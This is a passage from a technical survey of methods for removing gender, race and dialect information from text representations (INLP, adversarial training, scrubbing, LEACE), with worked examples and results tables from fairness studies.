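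Bias by neighbours, which Gonen and Goldberg had found with earlier methods, mostly persisted after INLP. For a list of professions, Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of each word's 100 nearest neighbours had originally leaned male or female. The correlation between this count and the profession's own original lean was 0.852 before INLP and 0.734 after it. They note that *chemist* may still be near words that once leaned male simply because those words concern science. Some of the remaining correlation may therefore reflect meaning, but a nonlinear classifier could still exploit it.

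They were puzzled to find that the vectors agreed better with human judgements of word similarity after INLP. The correlation on a standard test rose from 0.373 to 0.489, and they suggested that gender had been distorting the similarities. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that most of the gain came instead from removing dimensions, whatever they encoded. Linear probes were already close to chance after 12 to 14 rounds, and most of the improvement came between the 8th and 14th, when little gender information was left to remove. The researchers then removed only the differences between the class averages, a method they call mean projection, and followed it with 34 projections along random directions. This raised the correlation to 0.478 on average, and random projections alone raised it to 0.447.

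Mean projection without the random directions also reduced linear probes to chance accuracy, and it changed the vectors less. Of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, it changed 8, while 35 rounds of INLP changed 43. After mean projection, the small neural network recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy, slightly less than after INLP, so the extra rounds of INLP had not made gender harder for the network to recover.

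### Putting the projection into a classifier

In the classifier f(x) = W · enc(x), the projection goes just before the last layer, W. Ravfogel and colleagues first train the whole network on the target task. They then freeze the encoder, run INLP on its output for the training texts, and retrain only the last layer on the projected vectors. The resulting classifier is f′(x) = W′ · P · enc(x), where P is the projection and W′ is the retrained layer. Retraining is necessary because W was fitted to the full vectors and may depend on directions that P removes.

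The projection adds no computation when the classifier is in use, since W′ and P can be multiplied in advance into a single matrix. When the representation consists of word counts, this matrix has a weight for each combination of word and profession, so it shows how INLP affected each word. In the biography experiment, the words whose weights changed most were *ms.*, *mr.*, *his* and *her*. The weights for *specializes*, *practices* and the comma were also among the most changed, perhaps because of chance correlations with gender in the data.

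The position of the projection matters because a nonlinear layer after it could recover the attribute, as the small network did with word vectors. In the tweet experiments, the classifier was a small network on top of the DeepMoji encoder, so Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to that network's hidden layer rather than to DeepMoji's output. Even when only a linear layer follows the projection, its choices among many professions can reveal gender, as the example of the four corners showed.

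A projection is also specific to the encoder, layer and data used to fit it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) provide a ready-made matrix for BERT-base on their code's page, *nullspace projection*. They fitted it to the final layer's summary vector for biographies, and users must retrain the linear layer that follows it. They urge users not to treat the published vectors as "gender-neutral embeddings", because other gender biases probably remain.

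### Training each probe within one profession

A gender probe trained on all professions together can miss gender information within a single profession. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with equal numbers of each. Across the whole dataset, the coordinate is +1 for half the women and half the men, so it doesn't help a linear gender probe, and INLP leaves it in place. Among nurses, though, it identifies gender exactly. A profession classifier that puts any weight on it will score female nurses differently from male ones.

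Equal opportunity concerns this kind of difference, since the TPR gap for nurses compares female nurses with male nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore changed the first step of the algorithm for their classification experiments. In each round, they picked one profession at random, trained the gender probe only on biographies from that profession, and then projected the vectors for all biographies. In the example, a round on nurses would find and remove the coordinate.

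With this change, gender becomes hard to predict among people with the same profession, but it may remain predictable across the whole dataset, because most nurses are women and the vectors still have to indicate who is a nurse. The change therefore suits equal opportunity better than demographic parity. An attacker trained on the whole dataset may still predict gender even if the method has worked as intended, so the final test should also be run within each profession.

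Small professions need particular care. With 28 professions, 300 rounds average about 11 per profession, regardless of its size. The training data contain only about 900 biographies of rappers, while a BERT vector has 768 coordinates. With so few examples, a probe can easily find directions that separate the genders in the training set by chance. Removing those directions leaves fewer dimensions for every profession and may not hide gender in new biographies. Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead used one mean projection per profession, 28 in all, and reported results broadly comparable to those of INLP.

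### Choosing the probe, the rounds and the stopping rule

For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 100 logistic regression probes on word counts, 150 linear support vector machines on averaged word vectors, and 300 on BERT vectors. Any linear classifier can serve as the probe, but different types find different directions, and INLP removes only the directions found by the probes it uses, so it makes sense to test the result by trying to recover the attribute with more than one type of linear classifier.

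The designers call their numbers of rounds somewhat arbitrary. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used a more principled rule in *Amnesic Probing*, which applied INLP to find out which grammatical information BERT relies on. They stopped when the latest probe scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common value, on development data that the probes had not trained on. Even with a fixed rule, the number of rounds varies. For fine-grained parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues removed 585 directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed 765 when they repeated the experiment, and they attribute the difference largely to random factors such as the probes' starting weights.

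Rounds can also be treated as a dial between fairness and accuracy. On the tweets, when 80% of the happy ones were in one dialect and 80% of the sad ones in the other, about 180 rounds greatly reduced the TPR gap with little harm to accuracy, and further rounds lowered both more sharply. *Fair Enough* (2023) likewise charts performance and fairness round by round. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *fairlib*, a software toolkit that includes INLP, describe two ways to pick a point on such a curve. One is to set a minimum accuracy and take the fairest version that meets it. The other is to take the version with the smallest distance to an ideal point,

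DTO = √((a* − a)² + (f* − f)²),

where a and f are a version's accuracy and fairness, and a* and f* are the highest values achievable for each. If f measures only the gap between groups, either rule can select a version that levels down, so each group's own rate should be recorded for every candidate.

The number of rounds depends on the coordinates of the representation, so it does not measure how many dimensions gender occupies. *Null It Out* describes the gender subspace as spanning "dozens to hundreds" of directions, but that count also depends on the coordinates. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the vectors (S, N) need one round and the vectors (S + N, N) need two, although each can be calculated exactly from the other. In a simulation with eight coordinates and a concept that occupied two dimensions, removing one direction at a time took two rounds in the original coordinates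 and eight after each of 200 reversible distortions. Rescaling the features before INLP can therefore change how many rounds it needs, and a count from one encoder is weak evidence about another.

To check whether too many rounds have damaged the vectors, Elazar and colleagues remove the same number of random directions and compare the results. BERT predicted words with 94.1% accuracy before any removal, 89.7% after losing 264 random directions, and 61.9% after losing the 264 that INLP removed for coarse parts of speech. Most of the loss therefore came from the particular directions that INLP removed. For fine-grained parts of speech, however, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy was lower after random removal (4.9%) than after INLP (14.6%). So many directions had been removed that the comparison could no longer show whether BERT had used the grammatical information.

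The stopping rule needs data that INLP has not used. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, used INLP to remove sentiment from entire sets of product reviews, and then cross-validated new probes on the same reviews. The probes did worse than guessing, and their accuracy fell almost to zero when the reviews were represented as word counts. To see why, suppose that after mean projection there are two men at 1 and −1, and that the women's average is 0, the same as the men's. If we leave out the man at 1, the men's average becomes −1. He is now closer to the women's average, so a classifier that assigns people to the nearest average labels him a woman.

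Accuracy below chance is thus a sign that the test reused the fitting data, and this pattern can itself reveal the attribute. Johansson often recovered the original grouping perfectly with an algorithm that puts dissimilar vectors together. Anyone publishing projected vectors should therefore fit P on separate data. For a classifier, the usual division is enough, with P fitted on the training set, the stopping rule applied to the development set, and attackers trained and evaluated on texts used for neither.

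The balance of the probe's training data also matters, because a probe trained mostly on female nurses can score well by always predicting "woman", and its weights may then capture little of the difference between male and female nurses. Haghighatkhah and colleagues consider INLP more sensitive to such imbalance than mean projection. The word-vector experiment avoided this problem by using 7,500 words of each kind. In a profession with few men, a practitioner can give the men's biographies more weight or train on equal numbers of men and women, which discards data. Even when gender is balanced, a probe trained across professions may still predict gender from signs of profession, which the target task needs.

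### Several attributes and their intersections

A classifier can treat women and men alike, and white people and others alike, and still do badly on women of colour. *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) extends INLP to address this and compares three ways of dividing people into groups. With four two-valued attributes, treating each attribute separately gives 8 groups, and combining all four gives 16. Adding every partial combination, such as women over the median age regardless of race and location, gives 80.

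In each round they trained a linear classifier for each attribute or group, stacked the classifiers' weights in one matrix and projected the representations onto its nullspace, so that the projected vectors scored zero on every classifier. But with 80 groups, each round can remove 80 dimensions, and performance on the target task collapsed after four rounds. They therefore removed only the principal component of the stacked weights in each round, which is the single direction along which the weights vary most. This slows the loss of dimensions and gives much finer control over the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

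They tested the methods on two tasks. One was detecting hate speech in about 33,000 tweets, labeled with the author's gender, age, race and location. The other was telling nurses from surgeons in Bias in Bios, with gender and the wealth of the person's country as attributes. For comparison, they also trained constrained models, which learn the target task while limiting how far each group's TPR can differ from the overall TPR. The table gives test results for the fairest version of each method that lost no more than 10% of its performance on development data. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The other columns give the largest and average differences between a group's TPR and the overall TPR.

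| Method and groups used | Hate speech: F1 | Largest | Average | Nurse or surgeon: F1 | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.806 | 0.338 | 0.102 | 0.955 | 0.350 | 0.100 |
| INLP, separate attributes | 0.732 | 0.242 | 0.076 | 0.949 | 0.291 | 0.087 |
| INLP, full combinations | 0.736 | 0.258 | 0.064 | 0.956 | 0.313 | 0.090 |
| INLP, all combinations | 0.737 | 0.199 | 0.054 | 0.904 | 0.224 | 0.088 |
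| Constrained, separate attributes | 0.724 | 0.274 | 0.031 | 0.940 | 0.102 | 0.028 |
| Constrained, full combinations | 0.746 | 0.172 | 0.043 | 0.908 | 0.110 | 0.028 |
| Constrained, all combinations | 0.715 | 0.150 | 0.047 | 0.905 | 0.137 | 0.035 |

On hate speech, using all the combinations made INLP fairer without lowering F1 further. On the biographies, it reduced the largest distance but not the average, and F1 fell by about five points. The benefit also depended on how much performance loss the researchers allowed. With the loss limited to 5% on hate speech, INLP with all combinations lowered the average distance to 0.086 but raised the largest from 0.338 to 0.453, so at least one group ended up further from the overall rate than any had been before.

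The constrained models had a lower average distance in every matching pair of rows, and usually a lower maximum distance. This is expected, because they optimise the TPRs directly, whereas INLP removes information without regard to the target task. INLP's practical advantage is that it works when the encoder is fixed and only its output is available. Both distances leave out direction, so they do not show whether the groups with the lowest TPRs improved or the others got worse.

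## Training an encoder against an adversary

Adversarial training, unlike INLP, changes the encoder itself so that its representations reveal less about the protected attribute. The encoder trains alongside an adversary, a probe that predicts the attribute, and learns to make those predictions fail. An attacker, however, trains a probe only after the encoder is finished.

### One training step

Let h(x) be the representation of a text x, c the classifier that predicts the target label y, and a the adversary that predicts the protected attribute z. The loss L measures how bad a prediction is. In the version that Elazar and Goldberg used, two minimisations run at the same time:

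Adversary: minimise L(a(h(x)), z)

Encoder and classifier: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(a(h(x)), z)

The adversary's loss is subtracted in the encoder's total loss, so the total falls when the adversary's loss rises. The weight λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts relative to the target task's loss.

Standard software minimises one loss for the whole network, so it cannot run this contest directly. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) solves this by placing a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the adversary. The paper aimed to make image classifiers trained on one source, such as synthetic pictures, work on another, such as photographs, and its adversary predicted which source an image came from. The reversal layer does nothing on the forward pass, when the network computes its predictions. On the backward pass, when the network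 computes how each weight should change, the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before the gradient reaches the encoder.

Suppose a happy tweet in African-American English has the representation (1, 1). The classifier uses only the second coordinate, with a weight of 1, and gives "happy" a probability of 0.73. The adversary uses only the first, with a weight of 2, and gives the correct dialect a probability of 0.88. With respect to the representation, the gradient of the task loss is (0, −0.27) and the gradient of the adversary's loss is (−0.24, 0). Training moves against the gradient, so without the reversal layer both coordinates would grow and both predictions would improve. With λ = 1, the layer turns (−0.24, 0) into (0.24, 0), and the encoder receives the sum of the two gradients, (0.24, −0.27). A step of size one moves the representation to (0.76, 1.27). If the classifier's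 and adversary's weights stayed the same, the probability of "happy" would rise to 0.78 and the probability of the correct dialect would fall to 0.82.

The adversary's own weights get the ordinary gradient, because backpropagation reaches them before the reversal layer flips the gradient's sign. In the same step they move from (2, 0) to (2.12, 0.12), which improves the adversary's prediction. In a real network, the gradient also updates the encoder's weights, so training on one tweet shifts the representations of other tweets too.

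The choice of λ matters most when the target task and the adversary use the same information. If the classifier also relied on the first coordinate, the encoder would receive a gradient of −0.27 + 0.24λ for that coordinate. With λ = 1, the coordinate would grow by 0.03. With λ = 2, it would shrink by 0.21, making sentiment harder to predict along with dialect. Values of λ from different implementations are not always comparable. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer account of the method, the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and λ weights the adversary's loss instead. The encoder receives the same gradient, but λ also scales the adversary's updates.

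### Why a failing adversary proves little

If the best possible adversary can do no better than guess, the groups have the same distribution of representations. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore treat the adversary's loss as a measure of how different the distributions are, as long as the adversary is optimal for the current encoder. In practice, training updates the adversary in small steps while the encoder keeps changing, so the adversary may fail simply because it hasn't caught up with the encoder.

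The encoder can also raise the adversary's loss without removing any information about the attribute. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for tweets in African-American English and −1 for the rest, and an update swaps the two values. The adversary is now wrong about every tweet, but a new attacker could identify the dialect perfectly by reversing the meaning of the two values. Even when the adversary does no better than guessing, the classifier may still use the attribute.

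INLP avoids this instability because each round solves an ordinary classification problem on fixed vectors. Its basic form also needs only attribute labels, whereas the objective above also needs a target label for each training text and an encoder that can be retrained. Adversarial training can use a nonlinear adversary and change how the encoder represents the text, but it may never converge. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, who trained an adversary on a classifier's predictions in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), call the method "hard to get right and often touchy" and warn that it diverges quickly with the wrong settings.

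### Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg tested how much protected information an adversary fails to detect. For race, they used 166,000 tweets from the dialect corpus for training and another 10,000 for development. For gender and age, they used the PAN16 collection, with up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 users. Annotators had taken the users' details largely from LinkedIn profiles. The target tasks were predicting sentiment and mentions of other users, and the data were balanced.

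The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet word by word and updates a vector after each one. The final vector, with 300 coordinates, was the representation. The classifier, the adversary and the attacker were small networks with one hidden layer each.

On sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there, which suggested that the training had worked. After 50 passes through the training data, it was 49.0%. But a new attacker of the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, an attacker reached 59.7%.

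The adversary did remove some information. Without it, the attacker predicted race with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for an encoder trained specifically to predict race. Adding the adversary also lowered sentiment accuracy from 67.4% to 64.7%. When the target task was predicting mentions, the attacker's accuracy on race fell from 71.5% to 63.1%, and task accuracy barely changed (81.2% to 81.5%). For gender, the attacker's accuracy fell only from 60.1% to 58.5%, so most of the leakage remained.

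To check whether the encoder had hidden race only in the tweets it was trained on, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest. The attackers still reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy across the tasks, so overfitting did not explain their success.

To find the source of the leak, they also combined parts of two encoders, one trained without an adversary and one trained against five. The attacker reached 67.8% with the unprotected LSTM and protected word vectors, and 59.3% with the protected LSTM and unprotected word vectors. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the LSTM combined words, so deleting a list of revealing words might not remove it. The word vectors contributed too. Tweets that at least nine of ten attackers classified the same way contained rarer words than tweets that split the attackers evenly. A rare word appears in few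 updates, so adversarial training rarely adjusts its vector.

### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by adding hidden units, increasing λ, and training several adversaries from different random starting weights. The table shows some of their results. The columns for race, gender and age show the absolute difference, in percentage points, between the attacker's accuracy and 50%. The last two columns come from data skewed 80 to 20 by dialect.

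| Setting | Sentiment accuracy | Race | Gender | Age | Sentiment accuracy, skewed | Race, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 67.4 | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 79.5 | 23.5 |
| One adversary, 300 units, λ = 1 | 64.7 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 76.8 | 10.6 |
| 500 units | 64.1 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 4.3 | 74.8 | 13.8 |
| 8,000 units | 65.0 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 73.6 | 18.7 |
| λ = 3 | 65.8 | 10.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 71.5 | 12.0 |
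| λ = 5 | 50.0 | – | 6.5 | 3.2 | 50.0 | – |
| Two adversaries | 62.4 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 70.6 | 20.8 |
| Five adversaries | 63.8 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 71.5 | 8.6 |

Enlarging the adversary or raising λ had inconsistent effects. With an 8,000-unit adversary, leakage fell for gender but rose for age to slightly above its level with no adversary. Raising λ to 3 made race easier to recover, and at λ = 5 sentiment accuracy fell to chance. For age, λ = 5 gave the lowest leakage in the table, but accuracy on mentions dropped from 74.7% to 69.0%.

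Five adversaries gave the best result on race, with the attacker's accuracy at 54.8%, but training nearly failed. The sentiment classifier did no better than guessing for the first five passes through the data, and with ten adversaries it never learned the task. Elazar and Goldberg also tried making the adversary deeper, restarting it at intervals and giving it a head start, but none of these changes improved on the methods in the table.

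On the skewed data, the default adversary cut the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%. Of the changes tested, only using five adversaries lowered it further, to 58.6%, and sentiment accuracy fell to 71.5%. Some of that drop in sentiment accuracy probably occurred because the classifier could rely less on dialect, which helps predict sentiment when the two are correlated.

Small differences between settings in this table may be noise, since Elazar and Goldberg do not report how much the results varied between repeated runs. No setting was best for every attribute, and none removed an attribute completely. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that nobody should trust the adversary's score without also testing the encoder with an independent attacker.

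### How to test the finished encoder

These experiments, and later ones, support the following procedure:

1. Freeze the encoder and train a new attacker on its representations.
2. Test the attacker on texts by people whose writing appears in neither the encoder's training data nor the attacker's.
3. Give every target label the same mix of groups, in both the attacker's training data and its test data.
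4. Try several kinds of attacker, restart each one a few times, and keep the strongest.
5. Report the attacker's distance from guessing, next to its result on an encoder trained without an adversary.

Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their attackers on balanced data, even when the encoder had learned from skewed data. With balanced data, an attacker cannot predict the dialect from the sentiment, which the representation is supposed to contain.

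An attacker's accuracy should be judged by its distance from chance in either direction, because an attacker that is right 43% of the time on a balanced test would be right 57% of the time if its answers were reversed. Scores below chance can also come from reusing the fitting data, as they did in Johansson's experiments, so an attacker with such a score should be tested again on new texts.

Adversaries protect best against attackers like themselves. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) shows this for a different kind of unwanted information. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but the second sentence alone often reveals the answer. Both linear and nonlinear attackers recovered less of this clue when the encoder had been trained against an adversary of their own type. Training against five adversaries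 also left less of the clue than training against one, which agrees with Elazar and Goldberg's best result on race.

Recent work uses stronger attackers. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an attacker with five hidden layers three times from different starting weights and report the highest accuracy. They argue that the single-layer network common in earlier work underestimates leakage. They report only the best of five encoder runs for each method, so someone who trains an encoder once should expect a somewhat worse result. Choosing the strongest attacker on development data and scoring it once on the test set is safer, because the highest of many noisy test scores overstates leakage.

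### Does an attacker's success carry over to new people?

An attacker trained on many tweets per person may learn those people's habits instead of signs of gender or age. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), by Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, one of the original researchers, investigated this. They repeated the PAN16 experiments and set aside 10,000 test tweets by people who did not appear in the training data. They then applied the same attackers, without retraining, to other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts.

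| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16 tweets, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Outside PAN16, the attackers mostly did little better than chance, even on encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned patterns specific to one collection of tweets, which would not bias a classifier's decisions on new text. They also asked 28 people to guess the author's gender from tweets the attackers had classified most confidently. Average ratings for men's and women's tweets did not differ significantly, which suggests that the attackers were not using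 obvious signs of gender.

Barrett and colleagues' results are good evidence that one attacker's score on one dataset is a poor guide to leakage elsewhere. They are weaker evidence that gender and age cannot be recovered from representations of other texts. An attacker trained on tweets may fail on hotel reviews because people reveal their age differently there, and a new attacker trained on reviews might succeed. A company that wants to know what its encoder reveals about its users should train the attacker on those users' texts. Barrett and colleagues say that their results do not show whether adversarial training works well.

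The attackers also did better than chance on new authors within PAN16, so they had learned more than the habits of individuals. But with up to 1,000 tweets per person, the 10,000 test tweets may come from a few dozen people or fewer, which makes those percentages less certain than one would expect from 10,000 tweets. The study did not cover race.

At least one new benchmark has since kept test authors separate. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, built a dataset of Stack Exchange answers in which no user appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

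### Adversaries forced to differ

Several adversaries are of little use if they all learn the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty that pushes them apart. Each adversary has hidden layers of its own, and H_i denotes the hidden values that adversary i computes for a batch of texts. The penalty is

L_diff = λ_diff · Σ_{i≠j} ‖H_iᵀ H_j‖²,

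where the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. It is zero when the hidden values of any two adversaries are at right angles to each other, so each adversary has to find different signs of the attribute. It is also zero when all the hidden values are zero, and too large a λ_diff leaves the adversaries unable to learn.

Han and colleagues predicted sentiment from tweets, training on data skewed 80 to 20 by dialect and testing on balanced data. They kept the DeepMoji encoder frozen and trained two layers on top of it. The table gives averages over ten runs. The last two columns show how well a linear attacker predicts race from the final hidden layer and from the classifier's output scores.

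| Training | Accuracy | TPR gap | Attacker on hidden layer | Attacker on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Three ordinary adversaries did about as well as one, so the improvement came from the penalty rather than the number of adversaries. The TPR gap also varied less between runs with diverse adversaries (a standard deviation of 1.8 points, against 3.5 with ordinary ones), which makes the improvement unlikely to be luck. Accuracy rose because the test data were balanced, and a classifier that relies on dialect does worse on balanced data.

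Race could still be predicted from the hidden layer about 84% of the time, even though the TPR gap had fallen by almost three-quarters. A narrower gap therefore does not show that the attribute is hidden. The final layer had probably come to rely less on dialect, while the previous layer still encoded it. Han and colleagues partly blame the frozen encoder and say that none of the methods they tested offers meaningful privacy. Their adversaries also had a learning rate one-tenth of the main model's, so they may have lagged too far behind it to remove much information about race.

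### Adversarial scrubbing

Making the adversary's loss as large as possible is an odd goal, because the loss is greatest when the adversary is confidently wrong. If it gives the correct dialect a probability of 1%, its loss is 4.6, compared with 0.69 at 50%. But an adversary that is always wrong shows that the representation still reveals the dialect. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, instead reward the encoder for making the adversary uncertain. Their objective is

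L(c(u), y) − λ₁ · H(a(u)) + λ₂ · δ(a(u)),

where u is the representation after a small added network called the scrubber. H is the entropy of the adversary's predicted probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. The last term, δ, is approximately the probability that the adversary gives to the correct group.

The δ term brings back the problem that entropy was meant to solve. When the attribute has two values, the encoder can minimise δ by making the adversary always predict the wrong one, and a new attacker can then recover the attribute. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues saw this in practice and used δ only on a dataset with three gender labels. On that dataset, removing the entropy term raised the attacker's F1 score from 29.8 to 49.5, compared with 33.3 for guessing.

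Scrubbing was applied to BERT by retraining the whole encoder. When the task was predicting sentiment and the protected attribute was race, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race fell from 31.2 to 8.2 percentage points above guessing, and sentiment accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. Elazar and Goldberg's five adversaries had reduced the attacker's advantage over guessing from 14.5 points to 4.8, with a similar loss of sentiment accuracy. Scrubbing removed more information about race but also left more behind, because BERT had encoded more to start with.

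On PAN16, scrubbing reduced the attacker's F1 score for gender from 68.6 to 48.6 (guessing scores 50) without lowering accuracy on mentions. Scrubbing with a separate adversary for each attribute also hid gender and age together fairly well, with attacker F1 scores of 54.4 and 53.8. The biographies result is harder to trust because the reported F1 score of 99.9 for predicting 28 professions is far above the accuracies of roughly 70% to 80% that Simai and colleagues obtained after removing gender from the same kind of text. The high score may mean that the job titles were still in the biographies.

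Scrubbing protects only the layer that the adversary takes as input. On the race data, the attacker's F1 score was 58.2 on the scrubber's output but 69.7 on the BERT output that feeds into the scrubber. Anyone who reuses the encoder without the scrubber loses much of the protection.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how hard the attribute was to learn, using a score called minimum description length. An attacker first trains on 0.1% of the data and predicts the next portion, then trains on both and predicts the next, and so on. The total loss reflects both how many examples the attacker needs and how accurate it becomes. An attacker can end up predicting gender equally well from two representations, even though it needs a few hundred examples for one and many thousands for the other.

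Their paper proves that training does not leak the attribute if it converges and the adversary is strong enough to predict the attribute as well as possible. The second condition failed in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, where a new attacker predicted the attribute better than the adversary did, so the proof offers little reassurance in practice.

The 2021 attackers were default networks with one hidden layer, from a standard software library. Later tests found more leakage. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that a suitable nonlinear classifier can still partly recover protected attributes after scrubbing.

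### Replacing the adversary

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, argue that an encoder can be too difficult to optimise when it must make every possible adversary fail. They replaced the adversary with a "critic" that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which is the least total movement needed to turn one group's distribution of vectors into the other's. If the distance is zero, no classifier can tell the groups apart. But they used a linear critic, which can detect only a difference between the groups' averages. It would measure no distance between two groups with the same average but different spreads, even though a nonlinear attacker could still separate them. They tested the method on tabular data such as census records.

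Akbari and colleagues, and Simai and colleagues, replace the adversary with a statistical penalty that, with unlimited data, is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. The encoder then minimises a single loss instead of training against an opponent whose weights are also changing. Both teams estimate the penalty from a limited number of texts, so they still train new attackers to measure how much information about the attribute remains.

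In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) train text-generating models to forget stereotyped associations while retaining ones that contradict the stereotype. They also guard against overshooting, in which a model comes to favour the reverse stereotype. Their method changes what a model tends to write. Whether its internal vectors reveal the gender or dialect of the person writing to it is a separate question.

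## Later methods: exact linear removal and nonlinear removal

INLP can take hundreds of rounds to hide an attribute from linear classifiers, and adversarial training often leaves information that a new attacker can find. Later work found an exact condition for hiding an attribute from linear classifiers and a formula that meets it in one step. No such formula exists for nonlinear attackers, but methods published since 2023 hide far more from them than earlier methods did.

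### When a linear classifier has nothing to use

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that an attribute is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same mean vector. For example, a linear predictor of gender can beat one that gives everybody the same score if and only if the average vectors of the women's and men's biographies differ.

The first half has a short proof. Suppose a predictor gives each vector x the score b + w · x, and a loss L(score, z) measures how badly that score fits the person's gender z. The usual losses are convex, which means that the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average. Replacing every woman's score with the women's average, and every man's with the men's, therefore cannot raise the total loss. Since the scores are linear, a group's average score is the score of its mean vector. If both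 groups have the mean μ, then

average of L(b + w · x, z) ≥ average of L(b + w · μ, z).

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives everyone the same score, so no choice of w gives a lower loss than the best constant score.

The other half of the argument starts from the best constant predictor under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is proportional to the difference between the group means. If the means differ, a small change in w can lower the loss, so the vectors still contain some information about gender.

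The groups have equal means exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with the attribute. If gender is coded as 1 for women and 0 for men, a coordinate's covariance with gender is the share of women multiplied by the difference between the women's mean and the overall mean. Computing these covariances takes one pass through the data and doesn't require training a probe.

The theorem covers convex losses, but not accuracy. Suppose a coordinate is −1 for 90% of men and 9 for the other 10%, and 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%. Both groups average zero, so a logistic regression predicting gender gives the coordinate no weight. But guessing "woman" when the coordinate is positive and "man" when it is negative is right 90% of the time. A hiring rule that accepts positive values would accept 90% of the women and 10% of the men. The example is extreme, but it shows that the decisions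 themselves need testing even when linear guarding is proven.

### The smallest edit that equalises the means

Many matrices make the group means equal, including one that maps every vector to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses the one that moves the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − μ),

where μ is the overall mean. The calculation has three steps:

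1. Whiten: subtract μ and multiply by W, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance.
2. Project: apply Π, which keeps only the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with the attribute.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by W⁺ to restore the original scale, and subtract the result from x.

Take vectors with two coordinates, an overall mean of zero and variances of 4 and 1, with no covariance between the coordinates. Half the texts are about women, with mean (0.4, 0.4), and half are about men, with mean (−0.4, −0.4). The groups are thus 0.8 apart in each coordinate. Whitening halves the first coordinate, so the difference between the means becomes (0.4, 0.8). The projection onto that direction is

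Π = [[0.2, 0.4], [0.4, 0.8]].

After unwhitening, the matrix that LEACE applies to x is

P = I − W⁺ΠW = [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.2, 0.2]].

LEACE computes s = 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and subtracts s from both coordinates. The women's mean has s = 0.4, so it moves to (0, 0). The men's mean also moves to (0, 0). The point (4, 1) has s = 1.6 and moves to (2.4, −0.6).

An orthogonal projection, as used in INLP, would instead subtract the plain average (x₁ + x₂)/2. This would also equalise the means, but it would move (4, 1) further, to (1.5, −1.5). Each method subtracts a single amount s from both coordinates, so the squared distance moved is 2s². The average squared distance is 2 × (0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1) = 1.6 for LEACE and 2 × (0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1) = 2.5 for the orthogonal projection.

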